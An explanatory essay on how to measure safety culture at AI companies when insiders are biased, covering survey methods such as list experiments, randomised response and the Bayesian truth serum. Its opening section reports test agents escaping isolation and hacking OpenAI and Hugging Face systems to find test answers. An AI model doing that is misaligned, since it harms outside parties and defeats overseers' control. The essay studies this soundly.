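# Measuring how much AI companies prioritise safety when insiders have reasons to give the approved answer

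## What safety culture means and why it is hard to measure from inside

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals. The term comes from nuclear power, and other hazardous industries later adopted it. Researchers and journalists now apply it to AI companies, meaning the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These companies say that safety comes first, but the claim is unusually hard to check because most of the people who could confirm or deny it work for them, own their shares or left after a dispute.

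An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the difficulty. The company was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, pursuing a task on their own over many steps, and OpenAI meant to keep them cut off from the internet, but they got out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, which drew partly on an investigation by outside researchers. OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity on July 19, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

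OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know what the internal team had seen in May, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI later conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

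*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by Business Standard, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the breach. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Times reporters saw the messages, but the claim that no new security measures followed comes only from the workers. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

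Someone trying to learn in May 2026 how much priority safety had at OpenAI would have reached one conclusion from the company's published policies, and perhaps a similar one from a staff survey. They would have reached a different conclusion from the emails, but no outsider had them. Whether any measure available at the time could have detected what was in those emails depends first on what it was supposed to measure.

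### Culture, climate and decisions under pressure

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. Others used the term widely and loosely, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its members that make nuclear safety "an overriding priority" and ensure that safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the IAEA had widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general (ICRPaedia, *Safety culture*, 2019).

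The group wrote that attitudes are intangible, so anyone judging them has to rely on the tangible signs they leave. It also predicted that everyone in the industry would read its account of a good safety culture and respond, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added an appendix of detailed questions for organisations to ask themselves, and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist.

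Safety climate is narrower, meaning how much priority staff think safety really has in their workplace at a given time. Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, gave an influential definition in 1980, describing it as a "molar and unified set of cognitions" (molar meaning "as a whole") that workers hold about safety where they work (quoted in Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016, *Safety Climate in Organizations*). Griffin and Curcuruto describe climate as the surface of the underlying culture at one moment. Staff can report their perceptions when asked, but much of a culture consists of assumptions that people do not notice they hold. Many questionnaires labelled as safety culture surveys in fact measure climate.

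Zohar argues that staff judge how much their employer prioritises safety by what managers do when safety and production conflict. They learn little from rulebooks or slogans, since every employer favours safety when it conflicts with nothing else. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, give the example of a supervisor who tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule. The company's procedures have not changed, but workers in that group learn that production takes priority over them. Workers infer this from a pattern of decisions, not a single episode. In an earlier study of army units, Zohar and Luria found that the share of conflicts between safety and the mission that superiors resolved in favour of safety predicted the level of the safety climate. The consistency of those decisions predicted how far the soldiers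 agreed with one another about that climate.

An organisation's stated priority is what it says comes first, and its enacted priority is what its decisions show comes first. The two can match for years without anyone being able to tell, because a difference becomes visible only when safety conflicts with another goal. The executives' reply to the two OpenAI employees is direct evidence of enacted priority, because it put a release date ahead of a safety concern. The on-call decision of June 27 is weaker evidence, since people who care a great deal about safety can misread an alert. After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and held back its next model, Astra. Those decisions are also evidence of enacted priority, and they were expensive, but the company made them under intense public scrutiny and it is hard to say what it would have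 done unobserved.

Most of what AI companies publish about safety is evidence of stated priority. The main document is usually a safety framework, a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A framework becomes evidence of enacted priority only after the company has had to give something up to follow it, or has declined to.

### Who the insiders are

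An insider is a current or former employee, executive or board member of an AI company. Insiders differ considerably in what they can see and in how their answers could affect them.

Executives know the most about conflicts between safety and schedule because they decide them. They also have the most to lose, because customers, regulators, investors and recruits all hear what a chief executive says about safety, and no chief executive gains by announcing that it comes second. Careless and careful companies would both say "safety is our first priority", so the statement alone is almost no evidence that a company is careful.

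Safety staff see the tests, the exceptions and the arguments, but they have incentives both to understate problems and to overstate them. A safety researcher who says that the company ignores safety risks losing a job, shares and the access needed to do the work. The same researcher may gain budget and standing if colleagues think the dangers are large. In October 2026 three members of OpenAI's safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said that the company had fired them on pretexts, as punishment for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three had helped investigate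 the Hugging Face breach, and that they set out their side in a public letter, which OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a statement. Either account might be true, and in both cases a colleague filling in a staff survey the following week would have had reason to be careful.

If engineers, product managers, salespeople, lawyers and other staff outnumber the safety staff, they dominate any company-wide average. Many of them rarely see a conflict between safety and production first-hand. They may also want to protect the company because they have friends there or hold shares that would lose value in a scandal. Some took the job because they believed in the company's mission, and saying that safety does not come first would mean uncomfortably questioning their own choices.

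Former employees no longer answer to their managers, though some still have shares in the company or friends there. They are also a skewed sample, because those who resign over safety are likely to be the ones who thought worst of it. David Robinson, who says that he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he also argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the guardrails "guarantees periodic failures". The weight of the first remark depends on how far one trusts Robinson, but a reader can assess the second without trusting him because it is an argument about a practice that OpenAI openly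 describes.

Journalists can collect what insiders will not say publicly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but they are not a representative sample, and nobody knows what the people who did not talk would have said. A statement generally deserves more weight when the speaker has something to lose by making it, but even these statements come only from people who chose to make them.

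Incentives are only part of the problem, because an insider can be sincere and wrong. The leaders who dealt with the July outage at OpenAI could have said in good faith that they had the situation under control, because another team had the information that would have changed their minds. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay on how AI developers would have to run themselves, says that real commitment to safety among leaders and top researchers is an important part of a highly reliable AI organisation, but not the only prerequisite. Anonymity doesn't correct this kind of error. It helps somewhat to ask people what they have witnessed ("did a test go ahead this year over a safety objection?") rather than what they conclude about the company as a whole.

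### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a measure by several properties, and a measure can do well on one while failing on the rest.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. If fifty engineers answer the same questionnaire on two Mondays with no news in between, and their average falls from 4.2 to 3.1 out of 5, the score reflects something other than the company's priorities. Reliability is easy to achieve when everyone knows the approved answer, because people can repeat it indefinitely, so a very stable score from inside an AI company offers little reassurance.

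Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' safety frameworks against a list of criteria, including whether the company has a strong risk culture. One framework scored 75% on that criterion because its text explicitly mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. Such a score measures a document's wording, which a company could improve in an afternoon. Safety climate questionnaires have also had problems with construct validity. Griffin and Curcuruto note that earlier reviews had found more than fifty different variables or themes in them, and that some studies had included things such as personal beliefs and stress at work.

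Predictive validity is how well a measure taken now forecasts later conduct or outcomes. If a researcher scores ten companies in January, the scores have predictive validity to the extent that the low scorers override more safety objections by December. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, a study of industrial workplaces, argues that a component of safety climate should count as key only if it predicts actual safety performance. Predictive validity depends partly on construct validity. Griffin and Curcuruto report that questionnaires focused clearly on perceptions of the workplace tended to predict outcomes such as accidents better than those that mixed perceptions with attitudes. For AI companies, data are also scarce because there are only a handful of firms and not many serious incidents to predict.

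### Whether the idea carries over to AI

All of this assumes that a concept from nuclear plants and factories fits a software laboratory. David Manheim, in *Safety culture for AI is important*, thinks that AI badly needs a safety culture but expects it to be hard to build, for several reasons. Most safety cultures rest on routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with present hazards, and few AI risks can be handled that way. People stay alert to dangers they meet every day or that might hurt them personally, whereas the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. AI's norms come from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups, which value speed. Manheim also argues that everyone in aviation or nuclear power understands that work stops when there is a safety problem, an understanding that AI companies lack.

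The argument about routines is the weakest of these. The IAEA itself said that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically, and its account of safety culture included research and design organisations, whose work is hardly repetitive. Some recent work tries to write suitable routines for AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requirements for documentation, adversarial testing and layered checks, based on principles from the study of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. These requirements have no track record yet. But AI companies already have routines of a kind. On June 27 OpenAI had a monitoring tool, an alert, staff on call and a decision to make, but the judgement within that routine went wrong.

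Feedback is no longer as rare as Manheim described. Within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. But much of the damage fell on outsiders, as Manheim would have expected, and leaders can't learn from near misses they never hear about.

The argument from start-up norms holds up best. Robinson's complaint about trial and error fits it, and so does the reply that the two worried employees received. Joshua Saxe, a security executive quoted by the Times, described OpenAI as a laboratory that had grown very fast in four years and cared more about beating its rivals than about reinforcing its infrastructure. The usual answer is that other industries also lacked a safety culture at first. Manheim traces much of nuclear safety culture to the reforms that followed the accident at Three Mile Island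 in 1979, under heavy public pressure. A reader of his post objected that Chernobyl and Fukushima, both far worse, came afterwards. Chernobyl is a poor counterexample, because American reforms did not govern Soviet reactors, but Fukushima does suggest that a disaster can still happen in an industry familiar with the concept of safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from earlier technological disasters, warns that companies cannot install the elements of a safety culture with "predictable risk-reduction effects".

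Manheim's remark about routines also matters for measurement, though he did not stress this. Zohar and Luria found that safety climate differed meaningfully between groups within a single company, and that the company-wide climate affected people's behaviour only through the climate of their own group. The differences were smaller where formal procedures left supervisors less discretion. Research on new AI models is much less routine than production-line work, so managers have a great deal of discretion and safety climate is likely to differ widely between teams. An average across all of OpenAI's staff in June 2026 could have looked healthy even if the team running the cybersecurity tests worked under quite different priorities.

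## Why survey answers drift towards the approved one, and designs that reduce it

Employees of an AI company see decisions that outsiders never hear about, so surveying them is an obvious way to learn about the company. The main weakness of these surveys is social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer others will approve of rather than the true one. Survey researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly with questions about topics such as tax, drugs, cheating and voting, and some of their designs reduce the error. But the cleverer designs tend to need far more respondents than a company's safety team can supply.

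### Where the error comes from

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished impression management, in which respondents knowingly shade the truth for an audience, from self-deception, in which they believe the flattering version. An engineer who ticks "safety comes first here" because a vice-president will read the results is managing an impression. A colleague who remembers three overruled objections but regards each as a special case may tick the same box in good faith.

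John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, asked more than 2,000 academic psychologists in the United States about ten doubtful ways of handling data, such as reporting only the studies that "worked". Those who admitted to a practice rated whether it had been defensible, from 0 (no) to 2 (yes), and the average was 1.70. People who judge their own conduct this way could easily be sincere in describing their laboratories as rigorous.

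Paulhus also helped to develop the overclaiming questionnaire, which detects exaggeration by mixing real names and terms with invented ones. Anyone who claims to recognise an invented one must be wrong, but Weaver and Prelec (2013) point out in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that such claims can come from carelessness or lack of introspection as well as from lying. A safety survey could use this method by asking staff whether they have read an internal procedure that does not exist, although staff who found out might trust the next survey less.

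Fear of being identified depends on what respondents believe, regardless of what the surveyor does with the data. Suppose a survey records sex, four age bands, three bands of tenure and whether the respondent is a manager. That makes 48 combinations, so in a team of 50 many people would be the only one with their combination. A written comment can identify its author even without such details.

Some people do not answer at all. If 60% of staff reply, and 20% of them report that a manager overrode a safety objection, the rate among all staff could be anywhere from 12% (if none of the others saw this happen) to 52% (if all of them did). Surveying a larger company at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Many surveys have response rates below 60%. Only 36% of the psychologists whom John and colleagues invited took part, and a third of those dropped out before the end. The direction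 of the error is also hard to predict. Disaffected staff may ignore a survey that they think is pointless, or they may welcome a chance to complain. The most disaffected may already have resigned and so never receive the invitation.

Another error arises when one questionnaire measures both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. If staff rate both their leaders' commitment to safety and their own willingness to report problems, the two ratings may rise together simply because people who are happy at work give higher marks to everything. The company could then wrongly conclude that committed leaders encourage reporting. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, call this a halo effect and treat it as an error, h, added to all of a person's answers. If the true views are x\* and z\*, the questionnaire records x\* + h and z\* + h. Even when x\* and z\* are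 unrelated, the recorded answers have a covariance equal to the variance of h.

In the workplace surveys that Guiso and colleagues used, answers to two statements about the integrity and ethics of management had a correlation of 0.91. That might reflect a real connection, a halo effect or both. The safest remedy is to take the outcome from another source, such as incident records. Guiso and colleagues also controlled for answers on other subjects that the same halo should affect, including agreement with "This is a physically safe place to work". A study of safety culture could not use that statement as a control, because physical safety is too close to what the study measures.

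### What companies advertise and what employees report

In a 2015 Journal of Financial Economics paper, Guiso and colleagues also compared companies' stated values with their results. They read the websites of all companies in the S&P 500 in 2011 and found that 85% had a section on corporate values or culture. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites and integrity on 70%. These claims had no detectable relation to profitability, the frequency of class-action lawsuits or Tobin's q, which is roughly a firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets. The one exception was customer satisfaction, which was higher at firms that advertised integrity. Guiso and colleagues suggest that many of these claims are cheap talk, since it costs almost nothing to put "integrity" on a website.

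The employees' views were more informative. The Great Place to Work Institute, a consulting firm, ranks companies that apply to it and surveys a random sample of at least 400 employees at each. Guiso and colleagues had answers from 410,521 full-time employees at 679 companies between 2007 and 2011. They measured perceived integrity by how far employees agreed that "Management's actions match its words" and that "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". At companies where it was one standard deviation higher, Tobin's q was 0.19 standard deviations higher, profitability 0.09 higher and the unionised share of the workforce 0.24 lower.

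These effects are modest, and they remained after controlling for a halo effect. Employees may think better of their managers when the company is doing well, so the results do not show that integrity causes success. Perceived integrity was 0.21 standard deviations lower at publicly traded firms than at similar private ones.

*The Value of Corporate Values*, an early draft of the work by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011), compared the values on 197 companies' websites with employees' scores for the same values, including safety, and found no correlation. Managers' scores were no more closely related to the website than other employees' scores, although managers are supposed to pass these values on. The websites may present an image that has little to do with life inside the firm, or companies may practise some values without advertising them because their customers do not care. The sample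 also leaves out companies that never applied for the ranking, which probably include some of the worst employers, and this narrower range of companies makes any correlation harder to find.

*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (Sull, Turconi and Sull, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020) made a similar comparison with different data: the official values of more than 500 large organisations and 1.2 million employee reviews from Glassdoor. A value received more weight if the company listed few others. Innovation counted for 25% at Charles Schwab, which named four values, and for 5% at Quicken Loans, which named 19. The employees' score for a value was the proportion of those mentioning it who spoke of it positively. Across nine common values, the correlations between official emphasis and employees' scores were all very weak, and four were negative. The article notes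 that Boeing had listed safety among its "enduring values".

Glassdoor reviewers choose whether to post, and a review that never mentions integrity adds nothing to the integrity score. The Great Place to Work data come from random samples of employees, but the companies volunteered. Since the two sources have different faults and their results agree, it seems reasonable to conclude that an AI company's published values reveal almost nothing about the priority it gives safety in practice. The results are more encouraging about staff surveys. Employees in the Great Place to Work data presumably knew which answers their managers would like, yet their answers still correlated with outcomes measured outside the questionnaire. Those outcomes were mostly financial, however, and whether staff perceptions also predict accidents is a question for research on safety climate.

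### An outside collector and better questions

The simplest improvement is for someone outside the company to run the survey. In the Great Place to Work surveys, employees send their answers directly to the institute, without giving their names, and about 60% reply. At an AI company, an outside collector could hold the raw data, refuse to report results for small groups, and decide in advance what it will publish, so that management cannot withhold a bad result.

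Anonymity reduces false answers but doesn't eliminate them. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, describe a study in which Kreuter and colleagues asked university alumni about poor grades and checked their answers against the university's records. False denials were most common when a human interviewer telephoned, but were still common with an automated telephone system and online.

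Asking about events instead of attitudes leaves less room for self-deception, since a loyal employee can praise the leadership in general without thinking of any particular decision. The answer options also affect what people admit. John and colleagues asked 133 people at a conference of behavioural researchers about 25 questionable practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to an average of 3.77, while those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.02, and 64% of the latter group's admissions were "once or twice". Some people who had done something once apparently preferred "no" to "yes". But event questions can expose the respondent. If only four people were in the room when a manager overruled an objection, a detailed answer narrows the possible respondents to those four.

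Asking people about their colleagues lets them report a practice without confessing to it. In their main survey, John and colleagues asked each psychologist three things about every practice: whether they had done it, what percentage of other psychologists had, and what percentage of those would admit it. The answers give three estimates of the true rate, one of which divides the percentage who admit the practice by the percentage of those who did it who are expected to admit it. If 10% of staff admit to keeping quiet about a safety problem, and staff think only 25% of those who kept quiet would admit it, the implied rate is 10% divided by 25%, or 40%. For falsifying data, the most serious practice on the list, 1.7% of the psychologists in one version of the survey admitted it, while an average of the three estimates was 9%.

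That 9% relies partly on guesses, and people tend to guess that others behave as they do. In a small team, one well-known incident might also turn up in 49 of 50 questionnaires. To avoid double counting, the surveyor would have to ask how many separate incidents people knew of, and perhaps when they happened, which again makes respondents easier to identify.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer inside a count. The surveyor randomly divides the staff into two groups and shows one group, say, four harmless statements. Each person reports how many are true, but not which ones. The other group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have kept quiet about a safety problem this year". If the average count is 1.5 without the sensitive statement and 1.8 with it, about 30% of staff have kept quiet.

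According to *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to AI models instead of people, the subtraction works only if adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others and people report their totals truthfully. The protection also fails at the extremes, because an employee for whom all five statements are true can only answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive one is true. To make such cases rare, designers choose harmless statements that are seldom true of the same person. For example, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, put paying dues to a trade union on the same list as giving money to a candidate of the conservative Tea Party movement.

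The harmless statements add a lot of noise. If counts varied as much as they did in the survey by Rosenfeld and colleagues, a list experiment with 200 staff would have a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance) of about 16 percentage points, and one with 50 staff about 32. Better lists would reduce these errors, but hardly enough to make the method useful for 50 people.

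A double list gives a more precise estimate from the same respondents. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), every respondent answered two lists of three harmless statements, with the sensitive statement added at random to one of them, so each person gave one count with it and one without. The researchers also varied the order of the lists and required respondents to get a practice count right before they began. If the errors on the two lists are unrelated, this design cuts the standard error by about 30%, from 16 points to 11 in the example with 200 staff.

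### Randomised response

Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, protects respondents by adding chance to their answers. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019) write in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* that its purpose is to "inoculate the individual meaning of answers to sensitive questions".

In Warner's version, each employee draws a card from a pack. A known proportion p of the cards read "I have kept quiet about a safety problem this year", and the rest read "I have not kept quiet about a safety problem this year". The employee answers "true" or "false" and puts the card back without showing it to anyone. Nobody else can tell what a particular "true" means, but the surveyor knows p and can work out the rate for the whole group.

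Let π be the proportion of staff who have kept quiet and λ the probability that a randomly chosen employee answers "true". A "true" comes either from someone who kept quiet and drew the sensitive card, or from someone who did not keep quiet and drew the opposite card:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Multiplying out gives λ = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π, and solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Warner's estimator replaces λ with the proportion of "true" answers that the survey actually obtains. It works for any p except 0.5, where the two kinds of card are equally common and the answers carry no information. With n independent answers, the observed proportion has a variance of λ(1 − λ)/n. Dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies the error, so the variance of the estimate is

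λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

Suppose there are 200 staff, the true rate is 30%, and the chance of drawing the sensitive card is 0.75. The expected share answering "true", λ, is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.40, or about 80 people. The estimator gives (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.30, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/200)/0.50, or about 6.9 percentage points. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be √(0.30 × 0.70/200), or about 3.2 points. So the 200 randomised answers give about as much precision as 44 honest direct ones. A 95% confidence interval, calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such surveys, runs from roughly 16% to 44%.

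For a safety team of 50, the standard error is 13.9 points and the interval runs from about 3% to 57%. That is too wide to distinguish a team in which almost everyone speaks up from one in which most people keep quiet. Changes over time are also hard to detect. If the true rate fell from 30% to 10% between two annual surveys, a great improvement, the fall would be only about as large as the standard error of the difference.

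A survey answered by a whole team of 50 has no sampling error, so honest answers to a direct question give the team's exact rate. With randomised response, the randomisation alone still gives the estimate a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

The surveyor can reduce the noise by raising p, but each answer then reveals more about the employee who gave it. With p at 0.75, a "true" raises the probability that a particular employee kept quiet from 30% to 56%, which may not reassure somebody who fears for their job. With p at 0.6, the probability rises only to 39%, but the standard error for 200 staff grows to almost 18 percentage points. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, according to *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013).

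A newer variant, the crosswise model, does without cards. *More than random responding* explains that the respondent sees a sensitive statement beside a harmless one whose frequency the surveyor already knows, such as "I was born in November or December". The respondent then chooses between two answers, "both or neither are true" and "exactly one is true". The formula is the same as Warner's, with the known frequency in place of p. An employer holds its employees' dates of birth, so a staff survey would need to ask about somebody else. Höglinger and Jann used the birthdays of respondents' parents. Peeters and colleagues see practical advantages in randomising by computer, but staff might reasonably wonder whether a company laptop records the draw.

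### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, rewards honest answers without requiring researchers to know the truth. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to the geometric mean of its predicted frequencies. The full version also scores the predictions.

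Suppose 30% of staff say they have seen a manager override a safety objection, and the average prediction was 20%. "Yes" then scores the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.20, about 0.41. The other 70% say "no", and if the average prediction for "no" was 79%, that answer scores about −0.12. Respondents with higher scores receive more money, so the serum rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

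Honest answers should score better because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. An employee who has seen an override will usually estimate that overrides are more common than a colleague who hasn't. The employee also realises that such colleagues' lower estimates probably make the average prediction too low, and so expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, someone who has not seen an override should expect "no" to be more common than predicted.

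Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum with an overclaiming questionnaire, which let them measure false answers. In one experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of them invented. Some were told that the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores would receive $25 each. They claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a comparison group did, even when the researchers also paid 10 cents for every item claimed. In another experiment, the serum did better than asking people to sign an oath to tell the truth.

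John and colleagues used it to ask psychologists about their own questionable research practices, a subject with more at stake. The survey was anonymous, so they could not pay individuals. Instead, they told some of the psychologists that truthful answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice. In this group, 35.0% admitted to having presented an unexpected finding as predicted, compared with 27.0% of a control group whose donation did not depend on their answers. Similarly, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early after getting the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the control group. Admissions of falsifying data were also higher, at 1.7% compared with 0.6%, but so few people admitted to it that chance could explain the difference. Nobody knew the true rates, so the evidence that these answers were more honest is that more people admitted to things they would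 rather deny.

There is little evidence on the Bayesian truth serum from other fields. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of research on what people say they would choose or pay for, found very few studies that used it. In one study the review describes, the serum removed hypothetical bias for only one of the goods tested.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the serum also has dishonest equilibria, stable patterns of answers that score at least as well as honest ones. If all staff answer that safety comes first and predict that everyone else will do so, the predicted and actual frequencies are both 100%. The score is the logarithm of 1, which is zero, so nobody loses anything by joining in. Staff who know what their employer wants to hear could settle on such a pattern without discussing it. A reward of $25 or a modest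 charitable donation is also a small incentive for somebody with shares in the company.

### Tests against a known truth

Most studies of indirect questions assume that a method which produces more admissions is more accurate. Rosenfeld and colleagues could test this assumption against an actual vote. In November 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment to the state constitution by 57.6% to 42.4%, although a poll the day before had found only 44% of likely voters against it. Rosenfeld and colleagues later conducted a telephone survey of 2,655 people who, according to state records, had voted in that election. They chose 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly high, so that many respondents would have cast a vote against the amendment that they might want to hide.

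The official count in those counties was 65.3% against the amendment. When asked directly, only 30% of respondents said they had voted against it, and 19% gave no answer or said they did not know. In the randomised response version, interviewers asked people to toss a coin in private and say "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". Since the coin alone should have made half of respondents say "yes", the estimated vote in favour is 2 × 0.685 − 1, or 37%. That leaves 63% against, within about 2 points of the official count.

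The researchers also tried a list experiment and an endorsement experiment. In the endorsement experiment, respondents rated the state's governor, but half were first reminded that he had campaigned for the amendment. Lower ratings from that half suggest opposition to the amendment.

| Method in Rosenfeld and colleagues' survey | No answer | Average error in the estimated vote against, by county |
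|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 19% | 24 points too low |
| List experiment | 2% | 15 points too low |
| Endorsement experiment | under 1% | 7 points too high |
| Randomised response | 13% | 4 points too high |

These figures adjust for non-response, but randomised response may have succeeded partly by luck. When the interviewers asked how the first toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads, so some people had probably not tossed the coin or had misreported the result. Allowing for people who skipped the toss and said "heads" lowers the estimated vote against to 54.9%, still much closer to the actual result than the estimate from the direct question. The list experiment failed a statistical test of its assumptions. Because the researchers knew only the county totals, they could not tell whether any individual respondent was telling the truth.

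In an experiment, Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and offered a $2 bonus for winning a dice game. In one game, players silently predicted the roll of a die and then reported whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but one player in six should win by chance, and the excess of claimed wins showed that about 25% had cheated. In another game, players won by rolling a six on a die that the computer controlled, so the researchers could see who lied, and they found that about 5% cheated.

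Players then answered survey questions about whether they had reported honestly. After the prediction game, only 10% of the cheats confessed when asked directly. Two older forms of randomised response produced no statistically detectable improvement. With the crosswise model, almost 30% of the cheats confessed, but so did about 11% of the people who had not cheated. Its estimate of the share who cheated, a little over 15%, came closest to the true 25%, partly because false confessions made up for missing ones. Anyone comparing only the overall estimates would have judged it the best method. In the game with the computer-controlled die, the crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points, while the estimate from the direct question was roughly right.

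According to *Nothing but the truth?*, the false confessions probably come from people who misunderstand the instructions and answer at random, and they distort the result most when the true rate is zero or very low. This is a problem for safety surveys because the worst conduct, such as falsifying a test result, ought to be rare. At the rate Höglinger and Jann found, a crosswise survey of a 50-person team in which nobody had falsified anything would suggest that five or six people had.

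The Mississippi interviewers gave people a practice question and could help when somebody was confused, while the dice players worked through a web page for small payments. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Höglinger and Jann mention a review of research up to 2000, most of it done face to face or on paper, which concluded that randomised response was more accurate on average than direct questions, though results varied widely. They found newer online studies less promising. A survey of AI company staff would probably run online too, though technical staff may follow the instructions better than most people.

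For a company with several thousand employees, it might be worth adding an indirect method to a direct question, as long as everyone does a practice round and the survey includes an item whose true rate is zero to measure false confessions. For a team of 50, it is better for an outsider to ask directly about events. People may still deny what happened. In an anonymous survey, nine out of ten cheats in the prediction game denied cheating, even though the researchers had told them that their answers would not affect their pay. A safety team's report that no objections were overridden is therefore weak evidence that none were. If ten of its members independently describe the same override, that is much stronger evidence that it happened.

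## Safety-climate questionnaires and what they predict

Psychologists have studied safety climate since Zohar's work in 1980 and have often compared staff's answers with injury records, so safety-climate questionnaires have evidence about real outcomes that most designs for sensitive questions lack. Staff typically rate how far they agree with 30 to 60 statements about how managers and colleagues treat safety, and researchers average the ratings for a team, hospital ward or plant. The averages predict injuries modestly, and mostly in workplaces where the people who answer are also the ones who get hurt.

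### Building a questionnaire

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a survey of American nuclear power plants that followed all the usual steps. It began with 110 statements drawn from industry guidance, the IAEA, the regulator's inspection programme, earlier questionnaires and nuclear experts. In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each site were invited to rate every statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or to answer that they did not know. Just under half responded. The researchers had usable answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites, 97% of the plants operating in the country.

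Morrow and colleagues then looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer in similar ways. For instance, staff who agree that managers reward people for reporting problems also tend to agree that managers fix the problems. The researchers applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, or factors, to a random half of the responses. They found nine factors, including management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and a questioning attitude. They cut 50 statements, choosing ones that many people could not answer, that correlated weakly with the rest or that repeated one another. Then they tested the nine factors on the other half of the responses, because a pattern in one half might be due to chance.

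The nine factors were not very distinct. Management commitment and decision-making had a correlation of 0.93, which may partly reflect a halo effect. Small differences between a company's nine scores on such a survey are therefore weak evidence of real differences between the factors.

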